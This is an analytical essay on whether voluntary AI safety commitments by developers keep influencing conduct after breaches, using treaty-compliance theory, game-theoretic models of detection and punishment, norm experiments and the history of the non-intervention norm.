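# Do Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Hold When They Are Breached? Professed and Practised Norms Among States and Firms

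## What AI developers have promised, and what counts as breaking a promise

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to test, secure, report on or hold back its models. No law requires the promise, and no court will enforce it as such. Since 2023 the leading developers have made many such promises, and much policy depends on them. The British government, for example, hosted the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023 but refrained from regulating the development of the most advanced models (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

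It is unclear whether such a promise still influences companies after one of them breaks it. If that company goes unpunished, its competitors may conclude that the promise binds nobody and stop keeping theirs. But the promise may also continue to shape what others do, because outsiders still judge conduct by it, the company that broke it has to explain itself, and competitors may prefer a rule with some violations to no rule at all. Most of the theory concerns treaties because states have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies have.

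### Norms, professed and practised

A norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor should behave, such as the expectation that doctors keep their patients' secrets. A professed norm is one that actors state publicly, whether or not they follow it. A practised norm is one that actors follow and expect each other to follow. On many American highways, the speed limit is the professed norm and driving somewhat above it is the practised norm. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that the law does not require and no court enforces as such. In 2023, for example, several AI companies promised to have outside experts attack their models to find flaws.

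The highway example comes from *On compliance*, an article by the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) on why states keep or break treaties. They observe that average speeds on interstate highways run perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit. Most communities and police forces seem comfortable with that, and an officer is unlikely to pursue a driver within the margin. Yet drivers and officers both measure the margin from the posted limit, so the limit still affects how fast people drive. For Chayes and Chayes, the task of a legal system is to keep deviance within acceptable levels, which vary with the subject. Parties tolerate less deviance when they stake a great deal on one another's performance. In the 1970s, for example, American pressure ended South Korean and Taiwanese projects to build plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel.

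### Breach, amendment and exit

A party breaches a commitment in force by doing what it forbids or failing to do what it requires. The Soviet Union breached the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, when it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of the national territory and facing outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar stood seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. Soviet officials maintained for years that it tracked objects in space, then acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The treaty stayed in force throughout the dispute. The United States pressed the matter at the highest levels and tied it to progress on later arms agreements but, as Chayes and Chayes stress, never seriously pursued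 withdrawal.

Amendment means changing the text of a commitment so that it allows conduct it once ruled out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this on 24 February 2026, when it published a new version of its safety policy without the earlier promise to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, a change that Williams and Freund analyse in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. (Parties also rewrite commitments to make them stricter. The states in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, first agreed to halve their use of those chemicals and three years later agreed to end it. That raises none of the same worries.)

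Exit means openly leaving a shared commitment. The ABM Treaty survived a flagrant breach, but it ended in 2002 when the United States left lawfully, after giving notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause.

A count of breaches misses developers that amend their promises or withdraw from them. Chayes and Chayes note that neither amending a treaty nor withdrawing from it violates a legal obligation, though either may weaken the wider set of rules to which the treaty belongs. Suppose that three developers promise to let outsiders test every new model before release. One skips a test and apologises, another rewrites its policy to make testing optional, and the third withdraws from the promise. A year later, the count shows one breach, by the only developer the promise still binds. The count is most misleading where promises are easy to rewrite. A company can change its own safety policy alone,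 whereas a formal change to a treaty needs ratification and a dissatisfied party can block it.

Reinterpreting a commitment falls somewhere between breaching it and amending it. The Reagan administration wanted to develop a space-based missile defence, so it argued for a "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty that would have permitted full development and testing without changing the text. Chayes and Chayes read this as a way to avoid the political damage of abandoning the treaty outright, which suggests that even an administration hostile to the rule did not want to be seen leaving it.

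### The promises that AI companies have made

Four sets of commitments matter most:

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House on the safety of their products, the security of their systems and public trust. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*
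- From September 2023: individual companies promised the public, each in a document of its own, that they would match dangerous capabilities in their models with particular safeguards. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, developers promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks covering severe risks.
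- September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised President Trump, in a White House accord, that they would set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

### Why keeping a promise may change nothing

Checking whether AI developers kept their promises can mislead, because a developer can keep a promise without changing what it does. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule brings about the desired change in behaviour. Whaling treaties show that compliance can be high while effectiveness is low. For most of their history, the total quotas roughly matched the catch that the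 industry wanted anyway. On record, whalers kept within them almost perfectly, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Evidence later emerged that even this record was partly false, because the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its catch data.

Compliance can also be accidental. Raustiala points out that when the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, their pollution fell with their output, which brought them into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties they had done nothing to carry out. Conversely, a government that promises to halve its emissions and then cuts them by 30 percent has broken its word, but if it would otherwise have cut nothing, it has done more than a government that promised a 5 percent cut and delivered it.

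Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, built a general argument on this gap. They were answering scholars, including Chayes and Chayes, who held that states mostly comply with their treaties with little enforcement, and that future treaties would therefore benefit more from better management than from punishment. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was high but rejected this conclusion. States choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements they expect to violate all the time. High compliance may therefore mean that states will keep any agreement, or only that they sign agreements that are easy to keep.

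Their example is a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts. She counts about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras with less time to practise may have switched to easier music, so she can't judge the effect of the cuts from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

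The counterpart of musical difficulty in a treaty is what Downs and colleagues call depth, which is how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. In their worked example, two states each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. If the agreed cut is 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts require longer retaliation, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, including an interest rate of 5 percent, but the argument rests on the direction of the result.

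The historical record only partly supports the argument of Downs and colleagues. Several well-kept arms agreements were indeed shallow. The interim agreement of 1972 froze American and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at roughly the number each side already had or was building, and a successor treaty would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Trade rules, by contrast, became more demanding in the 1990s, and enforcement tightened alongside them. The World Trade Organization authorised retaliation automatically unless its members unanimously objected, whereas under the earlier system either party to a dispute could veto it. But the treaties around the end of the Cold War that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 percent look deep, and they had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues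 admit that they have no easy answer to this. They suggest that the cuts may look deeper than they were, since the Soviet political system whose plans would serve as the baseline no longer existed. That may be right, but it shows how much their argument depends on an estimate of what would have happened without a treaty, which nobody can observe.

### Why actors break promises

Chayes and Chayes argued that states rarely fall short of a treaty through deliberate defiance. Often the text is ambiguous. Trade rules prohibited import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented an arrangement in which Japanese producers "volunteered" to limit their own sales. Whether that broke the rule is open to argument. Other states lack the capacity to do what they promised. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol,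 only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report how much of the banned chemicals they used, and most of the rest were developing countries that could not gather the data without technical help. Compliance can also take time. When a treaty requires a whole industry to change, many parties will fail to comply at first, however sincere they are.

If most breaches have such causes, they should be met with clearer texts, technical help and greater openness rather than punishment. Chayes and Chayes treat the tendency of states to comply as a working assumption and do not think that anyone could prove it statistically. They ask, for example, how a count should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

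Downs and colleagues replied with examples of breaches that neither confusion nor incapacity explains. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which the great powers negotiated after the First World War, navies could convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The American carriers Lexington and Saratoga weighed closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret, and the United States failed to detect most of its violations. In trade, governments regularly broke the rules because domestic industries rewarded them for it.

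Both camps cite oil tankers in support of their view. From 1954 to 1978 an international rule limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers exceeded the limit many times over. Governments then switched to requiring a particular kind of ballast tank, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial explanation is that an inspector can see a tank but can rarely see a discharge. Downs and colleagues add that ports could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator some $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since the penalty was usable because inspectors could check for the tank, and it gave owners a reason to install one.

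The promises of AI companies offer some support to each side. They are clearly ambiguous. The White House promises of July 2023 covered models more powerful than any then on the market, while the version that further companies accepted in September covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A smaller company's new model could fall outside the first wording and inside the second, so two signatories could release similar models and have different obligations. Incapacity is a less natural excuse for some of the richest companies in the world, although Williams and Freund report a claim from the Anthropic official who led its 2026 rewrite that the highest standards of security are not yet achievable. The orchestra problem is, if anything, worse than it is for states, because states at least negotiate their commitments with others, while a company that drafts its own safety framework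 chooses both what to promise and how hard the promise will be to keep.

### What to ask of a broken commitment

Assessing any case starts with how demanding the promise was, because perfect compliance with an easy promise is weak evidence that a company changed its behaviour, while patchy compliance with a hard one may hide a real change. It also matters who could see a breach. The White House promises had no monitoring mechanism, as Wang and colleagues point out, so outsiders had to rely on what each company chose to publish. The last consideration is what followed the breach: a penalty, a demand for an explanation, imitation by competitors, a quiet change to the text, or nothing.

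The hardest question is whether the promise changed anyone's behaviour. Downs and colleagues propose estimating what the parties would have done otherwise from their behaviour when they signed and the trend up to that point. Both measures are crude, and both work better for tariffs than for AI, where a company's practices a year earlier may concern models it no longer sells. Another option is to compare signatories with competitors that never made the promise, where these exist, though companies that choose to sign may have been more careful to begin with.

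## How a norm can coordinate behaviour although it is often broken

A promise that no court enforces can affect what a company does if the company expects its rivals to respond to its conduct. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how much the company must care about the future and trust its rivals before keeping the promise is in its interest. The payoffs in the examples below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for AI companies, and different payoffs would change these thresholds.

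### A promise that each side is tempted to break

Suppose two developers have promised to let outside experts test every new model before release. If both keep the promise, each earns 3 from that generation of models. If only one skips the tests, it saves time, reaches the market first and earns 5, while the other earns 0. If both skip them, each earns 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a developer earns more by skipping the tests whatever the other does: 5 instead of 3 if the other tests, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both therefore skip them and earn 1, although both could have earned 3.

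This can change if the developers face the same choice with every generation of models. Suppose each keeps the promise until it detects a breach by the other, and never keeps it again after that. A breach is detected with probability p. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a developer gives to a payoff one generation away compared with the same payoff today. If δ is 0.9, earning 3 in the next generation is worth 2.7 now.

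A developer that skips the tests gains 2 at once, because it earns 5 instead of 3. If its rival finds out, it earns 1 instead of 3 in every later generation, a loss of 2 each time. Today that loss is worth 2δ for the next generation, 2δ² for the one after, and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the promise pays if this loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the gain:

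p × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ)/2 gives pδ ≥ 1 − δ, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ 1/(1 + p)

| Chance that a breach comes to light | Smallest discount factor at which keeping pays | Rounds the developer must expect, counting the present one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 5 |

In the last column, the discount factor is the chance that another round will follow. A promise can then survive even if three breaches in four go unnoticed, as long as the developers expect to go on competing for some time. But the promise fails even with perfect detection if a developer thinks that another round is less likely than not, for example because it expects its next model to give it a lasting lead. Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International organization*, a review of research on how states govern their common affairs, list similar conditions for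 cooperation in games of this kind: how many rounds the players expect, how heavily they discount the future, and whether one of them can defect swiftly and decisively.

### A promise that each side would keep if it trusted the other

In other situations, neither developer wants to cheat. Suppose that both would do best in a market where the public trusts AI, which requires both to test their models. Each earns 4 if both keep their promise to test and 2 if both break it. If only one keeps it, that developer earns 0 and the other earns 3. This is an assurance game. A developer that is sure its rival will keep the promise will keep it too, since it earns 4 that way instead of 3. If it is sure its rival will break the promise, it will also break it, since it then earns 2 instead of 0.

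Most developers will be unsure whether their rival will keep the promise. Let q be the probability a developer assigns to its rival keeping it. Keeping the promise then earns the developer 4q on average, while breaking it earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it when 4q ≥ 2 + q, or when q is at least 2/3.

So the norm can survive a good deal of cheating. If each developer expects the other to keep the promise 80 percent of the time, keeping it earns 3.2 and breaking it earns 2.8. At 70 percent, keeping it still earns more, 2.8 against 2.7, but at 60 percent it earns less, 2.4 against 2.6. Expectations can therefore fall a long way without visibly changing a developer's conduct, until a small further drop leads it to break the promise. That lowers its rival's expectations, and the norm may collapse quickly. Restoring the norm is harder than preventing its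 collapse, because each developer must again believe that the other is more than 67 percent likely to keep its word, and neither wants to go first.

Repeating a prisoner's dilemma also turns it into a problem of trust. With the original payoffs, a discount factor of 0.75 and perfect detection, suppose each developer either keeps the promise until the other breaks it or never keeps it. Over the whole future, two developers that start by keeping it earn 12 each, and two that never keep it earn 4 each. If they choose differently, the trusting one earns 3 and the other 8. A developer therefore does at least as well by trusting if the chance that its rival will do the same is at least 1/5. This threshold is much lower than 2/3 because a developer that trusts the wrong rival loses only one round before it stops.

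With more than two companies, the effect of a single breach also depends on which company commits it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described people who join in a behaviour once enough others have done so, with a different threshold for each person, and *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* points out how close this is to the idea that people follow a norm if they expect enough others to follow it. Among five developers, for example, A might keep the promise whatever happens, B if at least one other developer does, C if at least two others do, D if at least three do and E only if all four do. At first everyone keeps it. If E breaks it, each of the other four still has enough companions to continue, and the norm survives. But if A breaks it, E no longer has four companions and gives up. That leaves D with only two, so D gives up, followed by C and then B.

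### Why punishing every apparent breach fails

So far, developers could miss a breach but never mistakenly believed that one had happened. In practice they can make that mistake, because a company that publishes no test results may have skipped the tests or run them and kept the results private. Suppose a watchdog raises the alarm after half of all breaches, but also in one out of ten rounds in which both developers keep the promise. If the first alarm ends cooperation for good, cooperation has only about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten rounds even when nobody breaks the promise.

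False alarms also weaken the incentive to be honest, because a developer that may be punished anyway has less to lose by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma above, they raise the minimum discount factor needed to keep developers honest from 0.67 to 0.77. If the watchdog raised a false alarm in a quarter of all honest rounds, no discount factor would be high enough.

Shorter punishments do better than permanent ones if they are long enough to deter cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent punishment deters cheating, but a false alarm eventually ends cooperation, so each developer's discounted average is about 2.05 per round. Suspending cooperation for five rounds after each alarm also deters cheating and raises the average to about 2.46. A four-round suspension would be too short to deter cheating.

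*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analyses this problem for cartels, groups of companies that agree to limit production to keep prices high. A member can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if another member cheats, but also if customers buy less. In the model, the members limit production as long as the price stays above a certain level. When it drops below that level, they all compete freely for several periods and then return to the agreement.

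Oddly, price wars break out under this arrangement even though nobody has cheated. The members could work out that weak demand was to blame for the low prices, but if they didn't respond, cheating would become profitable. A price war may therefore hold the cartel together, even though it looks to an outsider like the cartel's end. Similarly, if AI companies stop keeping a promise for a while and later return to it, the lapse is weak evidence that the promise has lost its force.

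Tit-for-tat is milder still. A developer using it keeps the promise at first and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. This works well until someone makes a mistake. If A wrongly believes that B skipped the tests, A skips them in the next round, B retaliates in the round after that, and the two keep taking turns skipping them, each earning an average of 2.5 per round instead of 3. A second mistake can leave both skipping the tests in every round.

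Generous tit-for-tat solves this by forgiving some breaches, and the payoffs determine how many. A patient developer gains 2 by skipping the tests once, but if its rival retaliates, it earns 0 instead of 3 in the next round. To deter breaches, the rival must therefore retaliate against at least two-thirds of them, so it can forgive up to one in three. This assumes that it detects every breach. If a third go undetected, it must retaliate against all those it detects, so it can be lenient only when monitoring is better than that.

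Some agreements allow for leniency through an escape clause, which permits departures under stated conditions. Too much leniency also leads to what economists call adverse selection, in which a promise that nobody enforces attracts companies that want the good reputation it brings but do not intend to keep it.

### Why a breach does not refute a norm

The players in these games can communicate only through what they do. Governments and companies can also explain themselves, and Kratochwil and Ruggie think that people who study norms by counting violations miss these explanations. A failed prediction counts against a scientific law, but a norm concerns what ought to happen, so breaking it does not show it to be false. In their example, the law against drunk driving could remain valid even if half the population broke it, depending partly on how the community judged the offenders and what it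 did about them.

They therefore want researchers to study what follows a violation: the reasons the violator gives, whether it asks for understanding or admits guilt, and whether others accept what it says. They suggest that these exchanges may reveal more about how robust a set of rules is than conduct alone. Norms can also guide states before they accept an obligation. European states accepted the obligation to make their currencies fully convertible for trade and other current payments only in 1958, but the norms of the postwar monetary system had guided them towards that step for some years.

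Kratochwil and Ruggie's best case is France in 1968. After the disturbances that May, the French government took emergency measures against imports and asked its trading partners for "sympathy and understanding". Its partners in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar system of trade rules, gave it both, although neither the facts nor GATT law supported the request. Kratochwil and Ruggie saw the system at work, while other scholars saw cynicism, complicity and declining respect for the rules. They reasoned that France treated its restrictions as something it had to explain, and that its partners were willing to treat them as an exception.

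The assurance game helps explain why an excuse might matter. A breach does damage by lowering others' expectations of future conduct, and a good excuse can limit that damage by persuading them that normal conduct will resume. But a company that plans to keep cheating can offer the same excuse as one that does not. Statements are more informative when the speaker gives something up by making them. The Soviet Union gave the United States better evidence of its intentions by agreeing to eliminate its illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk than it had with its earlier denials.

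### Can anything show that a norm is dead?

One objection is that this argument makes norms impossible to disprove. If a company keeps its promise, the norm is working. If it breaks the promise and apologises, the apology shows that the norm has force. If it doesn't apologise but others complain, their complaints show the same thing.

Kratochwil and Ruggie accept that conduct alone can settle the matter where noncompliance is "widespread, persistent, and unexcused". This answers the objection in principle, but the condition is very hard to meet because governments and large companies employ people to write excuses. A norm could therefore lose all its influence long before anyone broke it without giving a reason.

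The argument is more useful when stated as predictions before a breach. If a norm has force, we should expect violators to hide, deny or justify what they did. We should expect others to demand an explanation and to accept good excuses more readily than bad ones. The violator should also face some consequence or return to compliance. If instead a company breaks a promise openly, gives no reason, draws no complaint and is copied by its competitors, the norm has lost its force, even if all the companies still have the promise on their websites.

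By this standard, the French case is weaker than Kratochwil and Ruggie suggest. France's partners accepted an excuse that had no basis in the rules, so their response may have reflected France's importance as much as the strength of the norm. Kratochwil and Ruggie concede that power can influence such exchanges and that speakers can manipulate them, but argue that researchers should then treat the evidence carefully, not ignore it. That is reasonable, but one friendly exchange can't show whether France's partners respected the rule or were reluctant to quarrel with a major trading partner. It would help to know whether a smaller country with the same excuse would have met the same sympathy.

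A norm can survive in speech without guiding conduct. Stephen Krasner's term "organized hypocrisy" describes norms that states have long affirmed widely and violated frequently. Such a norm might pass every test of justification and response while compliance stays far below the level at which keeping a promise is worthwhile in the assurance game.

### What people do when conduct and stated opinion conflict

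Experiments can partly answer whether people care more about what others do or what others say. *Do the Right Thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2007) distinguishes what a person expects others to do from what the person believes others think one ought to do. This is close to the distinction between a practised norm and a professed norm.

*Dictator Game Giving* (Raihani and McAuliffe, 2014) describes an experiment that used the dictator game, in which one player receives money and decides how much to share with a second player, who has no say. Before the dictators chose, the experimenters gave them information about other dictators. Some learned that most others had been fair, giving away at least 40 percent of the money, or that most had been selfish, giving 20 percent or less. Others learned which of these two amounts most dictators thought people should give. Still others received conflicting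 messages, either that most people favoured fairness but acted selfishly, or that most favoured selfishness but acted fairly.

When the messages did not conflict, dictators made fair splits more often after hearing that others were fair, or thought people should be fair, than after hearing the opposite. When the messages conflicted, the share of fair splits was the same whether the message about conduct or the message about opinion favoured fairness. Taken alone, this suggests that conduct and opinion influenced dictators about equally.

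The finding in the paper's subtitle, *But Only if Others do so*, comes from a further analysis of the dictators' own beliefs. *Do the Right Thing* reports that dictators who expected other dictators to share fairly were more likely to do so themselves. Their beliefs about what others thought right had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for expected conduct. This evidence is weaker than the title implies, because the experimenters controlled which message each dictator saw but not what each dictator believed, and generous people may assume that others are generous too. *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices* notes that, in general, behaviour can correlate with expectations even if changing the expectations would not change the behaviour.

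Raihani and McAuliffe found nearly the opposite in their own test. They recruited 1,200 dictators online, gave each a dollar to divide and assigned them to six groups of about 200. Two groups read that most dictators gave at least a certain amount, which was 20 cents for one group and 50 cents for the other. Two more groups read a suggestion that they give at least 20 cents or at least 50 cents. The last two, for comparison, read an irrelevant fact about the ages of people on the website. Statements about what others gave had no clear effect, whereas the suggestions made people more likely to give at least the amount named.

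The amount named in the message also mattered. When it was 50 cents, 55.6 percent of dictators gave at least 50 cents, compared with 39.7 percent when it was 20 cents. But more dictators met the lower target, with 69.1 percent of those who read about 20 cents giving at least that much. A demanding norm can therefore improve behaviour even though more people breach it.

The two experiments do not directly contradict each other, because Raihani and McAuliffe never gave anyone conflicting messages, and an anonymous suggestion differs from the opinion of one's fellow players. Their results were also noisy. In the two comparison groups, which differed only in the fact about ages, 48.4 percent and 37.7 percent gave half or more.

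Field studies suggest that reporting bad conduct can spread it. Raihani and McAuliffe describe a study in an American forest where visitors were stealing petrified wood. Signs prohibited the theft, but visitors stole more when other signs told them that many people before them had taken wood. In another study, researchers told 287 households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. This increase disappeared when the researchers added a smiling or sad face to show approval or disapproval.

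If companies respond similarly, a report that most AI developers have broken a promise could encourage the rest to break it, unless the report also made clear that others disapprove. People also tend to infer what is acceptable from what is common, as *Experiments on norm focusing and losses in dictator games* notes, so frequent breaches could eventually change the professed norm too. The comparison is limited, though, because a company's decision to release a model involves managers, lawyers and investors, and far more than a dollar is at stake.

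### Disputing how a norm applies and disputing whether it is valid

A driver stopped for drunk driving might say that he had only one glass, or that the state has no business telling people what to drink. The first answer accepts the law but disputes whether it covers his case, while the second rejects the law. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) use this distinction to explain why disputes strengthen some international norms and weaken others. They argue that disputes over a norm's application do not call the norm itself into question, whereas disputes over its validity often weaken it over time.

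When two governments argue about whether a rule covers a particular case, both assume that the rule binds them, and their argument may make the rule clearer. But a government that argues against the rule itself gives others reason to expect that it will break the rule again whenever the occasion arises.

In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) later examined the claim in six cases. Four are contemporary: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, the duty to prosecute international crimes and the moratorium on commercial whaling. Two are historical: privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy vessels, and the transatlantic slave trade. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims and to stay robust when challengers disputed only their application. *International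 Norm Disputes* adds that disputes over application must not become permanent; a rule that never seems to cover the case at hand no longer has much effect.

In the contemporary cases, challengers moved from disputing how a norm applied to attacking the norm itself because they thought international institutions followed unfair procedures. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered. If the contemporary pattern holds for companies, a developer that thinks a promise binds it more tightly than it binds its competitors may first ask for an exception and later reject the promise.

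Six cases cannot rule out the possibility that governments attack a norm because it is already losing support, which would make the dispute a symptom of the decline rather than its cause. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion*, a review by Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), discusses contestation alongside several other explanations, including coercion, stigma, precedent and the writing of norms into law. *Bringing the Outsiders in* (Smetana and Onderco, 2019) observes that scholars know a good deal about how norms change but much less about the role of violations.

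Disputes over how a rule applies can also be hard to tell apart from disputes over the rule itself. The Reagan administration's "broad interpretation" of the ABM Treaty was formally a dispute over application, but it would have had nearly the same effect as rejecting the rule. Similarly, a developer that says its new model falls outside the wording of a promise is disputing how the promise applies. Whether this is harmless depends on whether the promise would still cover any future model.

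A developer that deletes a safety promise because it no longer thinks such promises are sensible is disputing the validity of the shared norm. If Deitelhoff and Zimmermann are right, this can harm the norm more than breaking the promise and apologising would.

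## Non-intervention between states

Governments have long professed that they should leave one another's internal affairs alone, and have often failed to do so. The modern text of the rule begins with the United Nations Charter of 1945, which in Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) forbids the United Nations itself, but not individual states, to intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Friendly Relations Declaration, which the General Assembly adopted in 1970, goes further and denies every state the right to intervene in another's affairs, directly or indirectly, for any reason. It also forbids governments to finance or organise armed attempts to overthrow one another.

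The scope of the non-intervention rule is unclear. Krasner (1997), in *Pervasive Not Perverse*, notes that Oppenheim's, a standard legal textbook, counts only coercive acts as intervention, so a government may withdraw aid, stop exports or refuse recognition without breaking the rule. Weaker states have often wanted a broader ban. The Charter of the Organization of American States, for example, prohibits any form of interference, not only armed force. A government that secretly funds a foreign party's election campaign probably breaks the broad version of the rule but not the narrow one.

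### Why rulers affirm a rule they break

Stephen Krasner, the American political scientist who described sovereignty as organized hypocrisy, argues that states have never consistently followed the rule against intervening in each other's internal affairs. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, Krasner (2001) credits the rule to two eighteenth-century jurists, Emmerich de Vattel and Christian Wolff. Many scholars trace it to the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, even though that settlement included rules for how German princes should treat religious minorities. Latin American states championed non-intervention in the nineteenth century because they were weak, and the United States formally accepted it only in the 1930s.

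Krasner thinks that much of the confusion comes from using "sovereignty" for four different things:

- Interdependence sovereignty is a government's ability to control what crosses its borders, such as money, people and disease.
- Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority within its territory and its ability to make that authority effective.
- Vattelian sovereignty, which Krasner used to call Westphalian, is the exclusion of outside authority from that territory.
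- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states, which allows a state to make treaties.

A state can have some kinds of sovereignty without the others. During the Cold War, the countries of Eastern Europe had recognition but little Vattelian sovereignty, because the Soviet Union controlled so much of their politics. Members of the European Union voluntarily gave up some of their Vattelian sovereignty by using their legal right to make treaties. The rule against intervention protects only Vattelian sovereignty. Krasner finds in *Sovereignty* that rulers have treated this rule more provisionally than the rules of recognition, which they have usually honoured.

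To explain this, Krasner borrows a distinction between two ways of deciding. A ruler following a logic of appropriateness asks what someone in his position ought to do, while one following a logic of consequences asks which option serves him best. Krasner expects the logic of consequences to prevail in international politics because strong states can impose their wishes on weak ones, and rulers depend on supporters at home who may not share international norms. There is also no authority to settle which norm applies when two conflict, as non-intervention and human rights often do.

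Rulers still have reasons to affirm the rule. They have to appeal to several audiences at once, and a principle that everyone understands is useful when somebody else breaks it. They may also give up very little by affirming a norm. By September 1987 the Soviet Union had ratified 14 of the 22 United Nations human rights instruments then existing, while the United States had ratified six. Krasner suggests that repressive governments sign such agreements out of cynicism, to impress third parties, or because signing seems to be what modern states do.

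Krasner lists many violations, but only some of them break the rule against intervention. After losing a war with Turkey in 1897, Greece let a commission of foreign powers control the revenues that would pay its debts, because it could not get new loans otherwise. Krasner calls such a bargain a contract. He also includes conventions, such as human rights treaties, in which a government accepts outside scrutiny whatever the other signatories do. Coercion and imposition, such as the Soviet installation of communist governments, differ because they leave the target worse off, and only they clearly breach the narrow rule. Greece's creditors pressed it hard, so its consent was hardly free, but a state that trades some autonomy for a loan has not necessarily suffered an intervention. Krasner's list is therefore better evidence that states have rarely been fully independent than that other states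 often broke their word.

### The constructivist reply

Constructivists hold that shared ideas help create the states and interests that other theories take for granted. Philpott (2001), in *Usurping the Sovereignty of Sovereignty?*, makes their case against Krasner, beginning with the charge of selection bias. Krasner collects cases where rulers compromised sovereignty but does not compare them with cases where they respected it. Most states, most of the time, have run their own courts, schools and taxes without outside control. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether violations are routine, or whether the norm influenced the governments that complied.

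Philpott's deeper objection is that Krasner judges norms only by compliance and so overlooks rules that define what a state is. In chess, for example, a player who moves a bishop other than diagonally is no longer playing chess. Krasner replies that international politics has no such rules, since a ruler can hand his finances to foreign bondholders and his country will still be a state. Philpott accepts the contrast with chess but prefers a comparison with informal basketball, in which players foul constantly. An act counts as a foul only because rules define the game, he argues, and it likewise counts as an intervention only if the target had a right to run its own affairs. He also asks why states would keep returning to a rule they constantly violate.

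Krasner's later restatement partly answers this. He still thought that leaders calculate which of several conflicting principles will serve them. But he added that the principles of sovereignty last because they are focal points, which all states know and can use to coordinate. The principles also suit most leaders, and replacing them could be prohibitively difficult. Keohane (2010), in *Stephen Krasner*, similarly argues that norms can provide the common knowledge needed for coordination, even when they do not determine what anyone does.

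This means the two sides are much closer than they sound. However, it explains the survival of the state better than it explains respect for the ban on intervention, because two great powers can fully agree about which government rules Guatemala while one of them plans to overthrow it.

### Counting the breaches

Kegley, Raymond and Hermann (1998), in *The Rise and Fall of the Nonintervention Norm*, measured the professed norm by scoring 275 legal treatises written between 1815 and 1996. They used a scale from one (no support for intervention) to five (strong support) and averaged the scores for each five-year period. Support for intervention rose and fell during the nineteenth century, then declined for most of the twentieth. The rule against intervention was strongest in the mid-1960s or around 1970 (the article gives both dates). After that, legal writers accepted more exceptions, such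 as interventions to stop civil wars, protect human rights or promote democracy.

Breaches do not seem to have destroyed the norm quickly. Legal opinion was still hardening against intervention when the United States intervened in Guatemala in 1954 and the Dominican Republic in 1965, and when the Soviet Union sent troops into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Kegley and colleagues believe that such episodes reduced confidence in the rule, and its later decline could be a delayed effect. But the exceptions that weakened the rule were mostly ones that governments and lawyers argued for openly, and few of them would have excused the superpowers' actions in those four countries. Kegley and colleagues warn against confident causal conclusions, and their definition of intervention excludes covert acts, which is a large omission. A legal treatise is also an imperfect guide to what governments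 believe.

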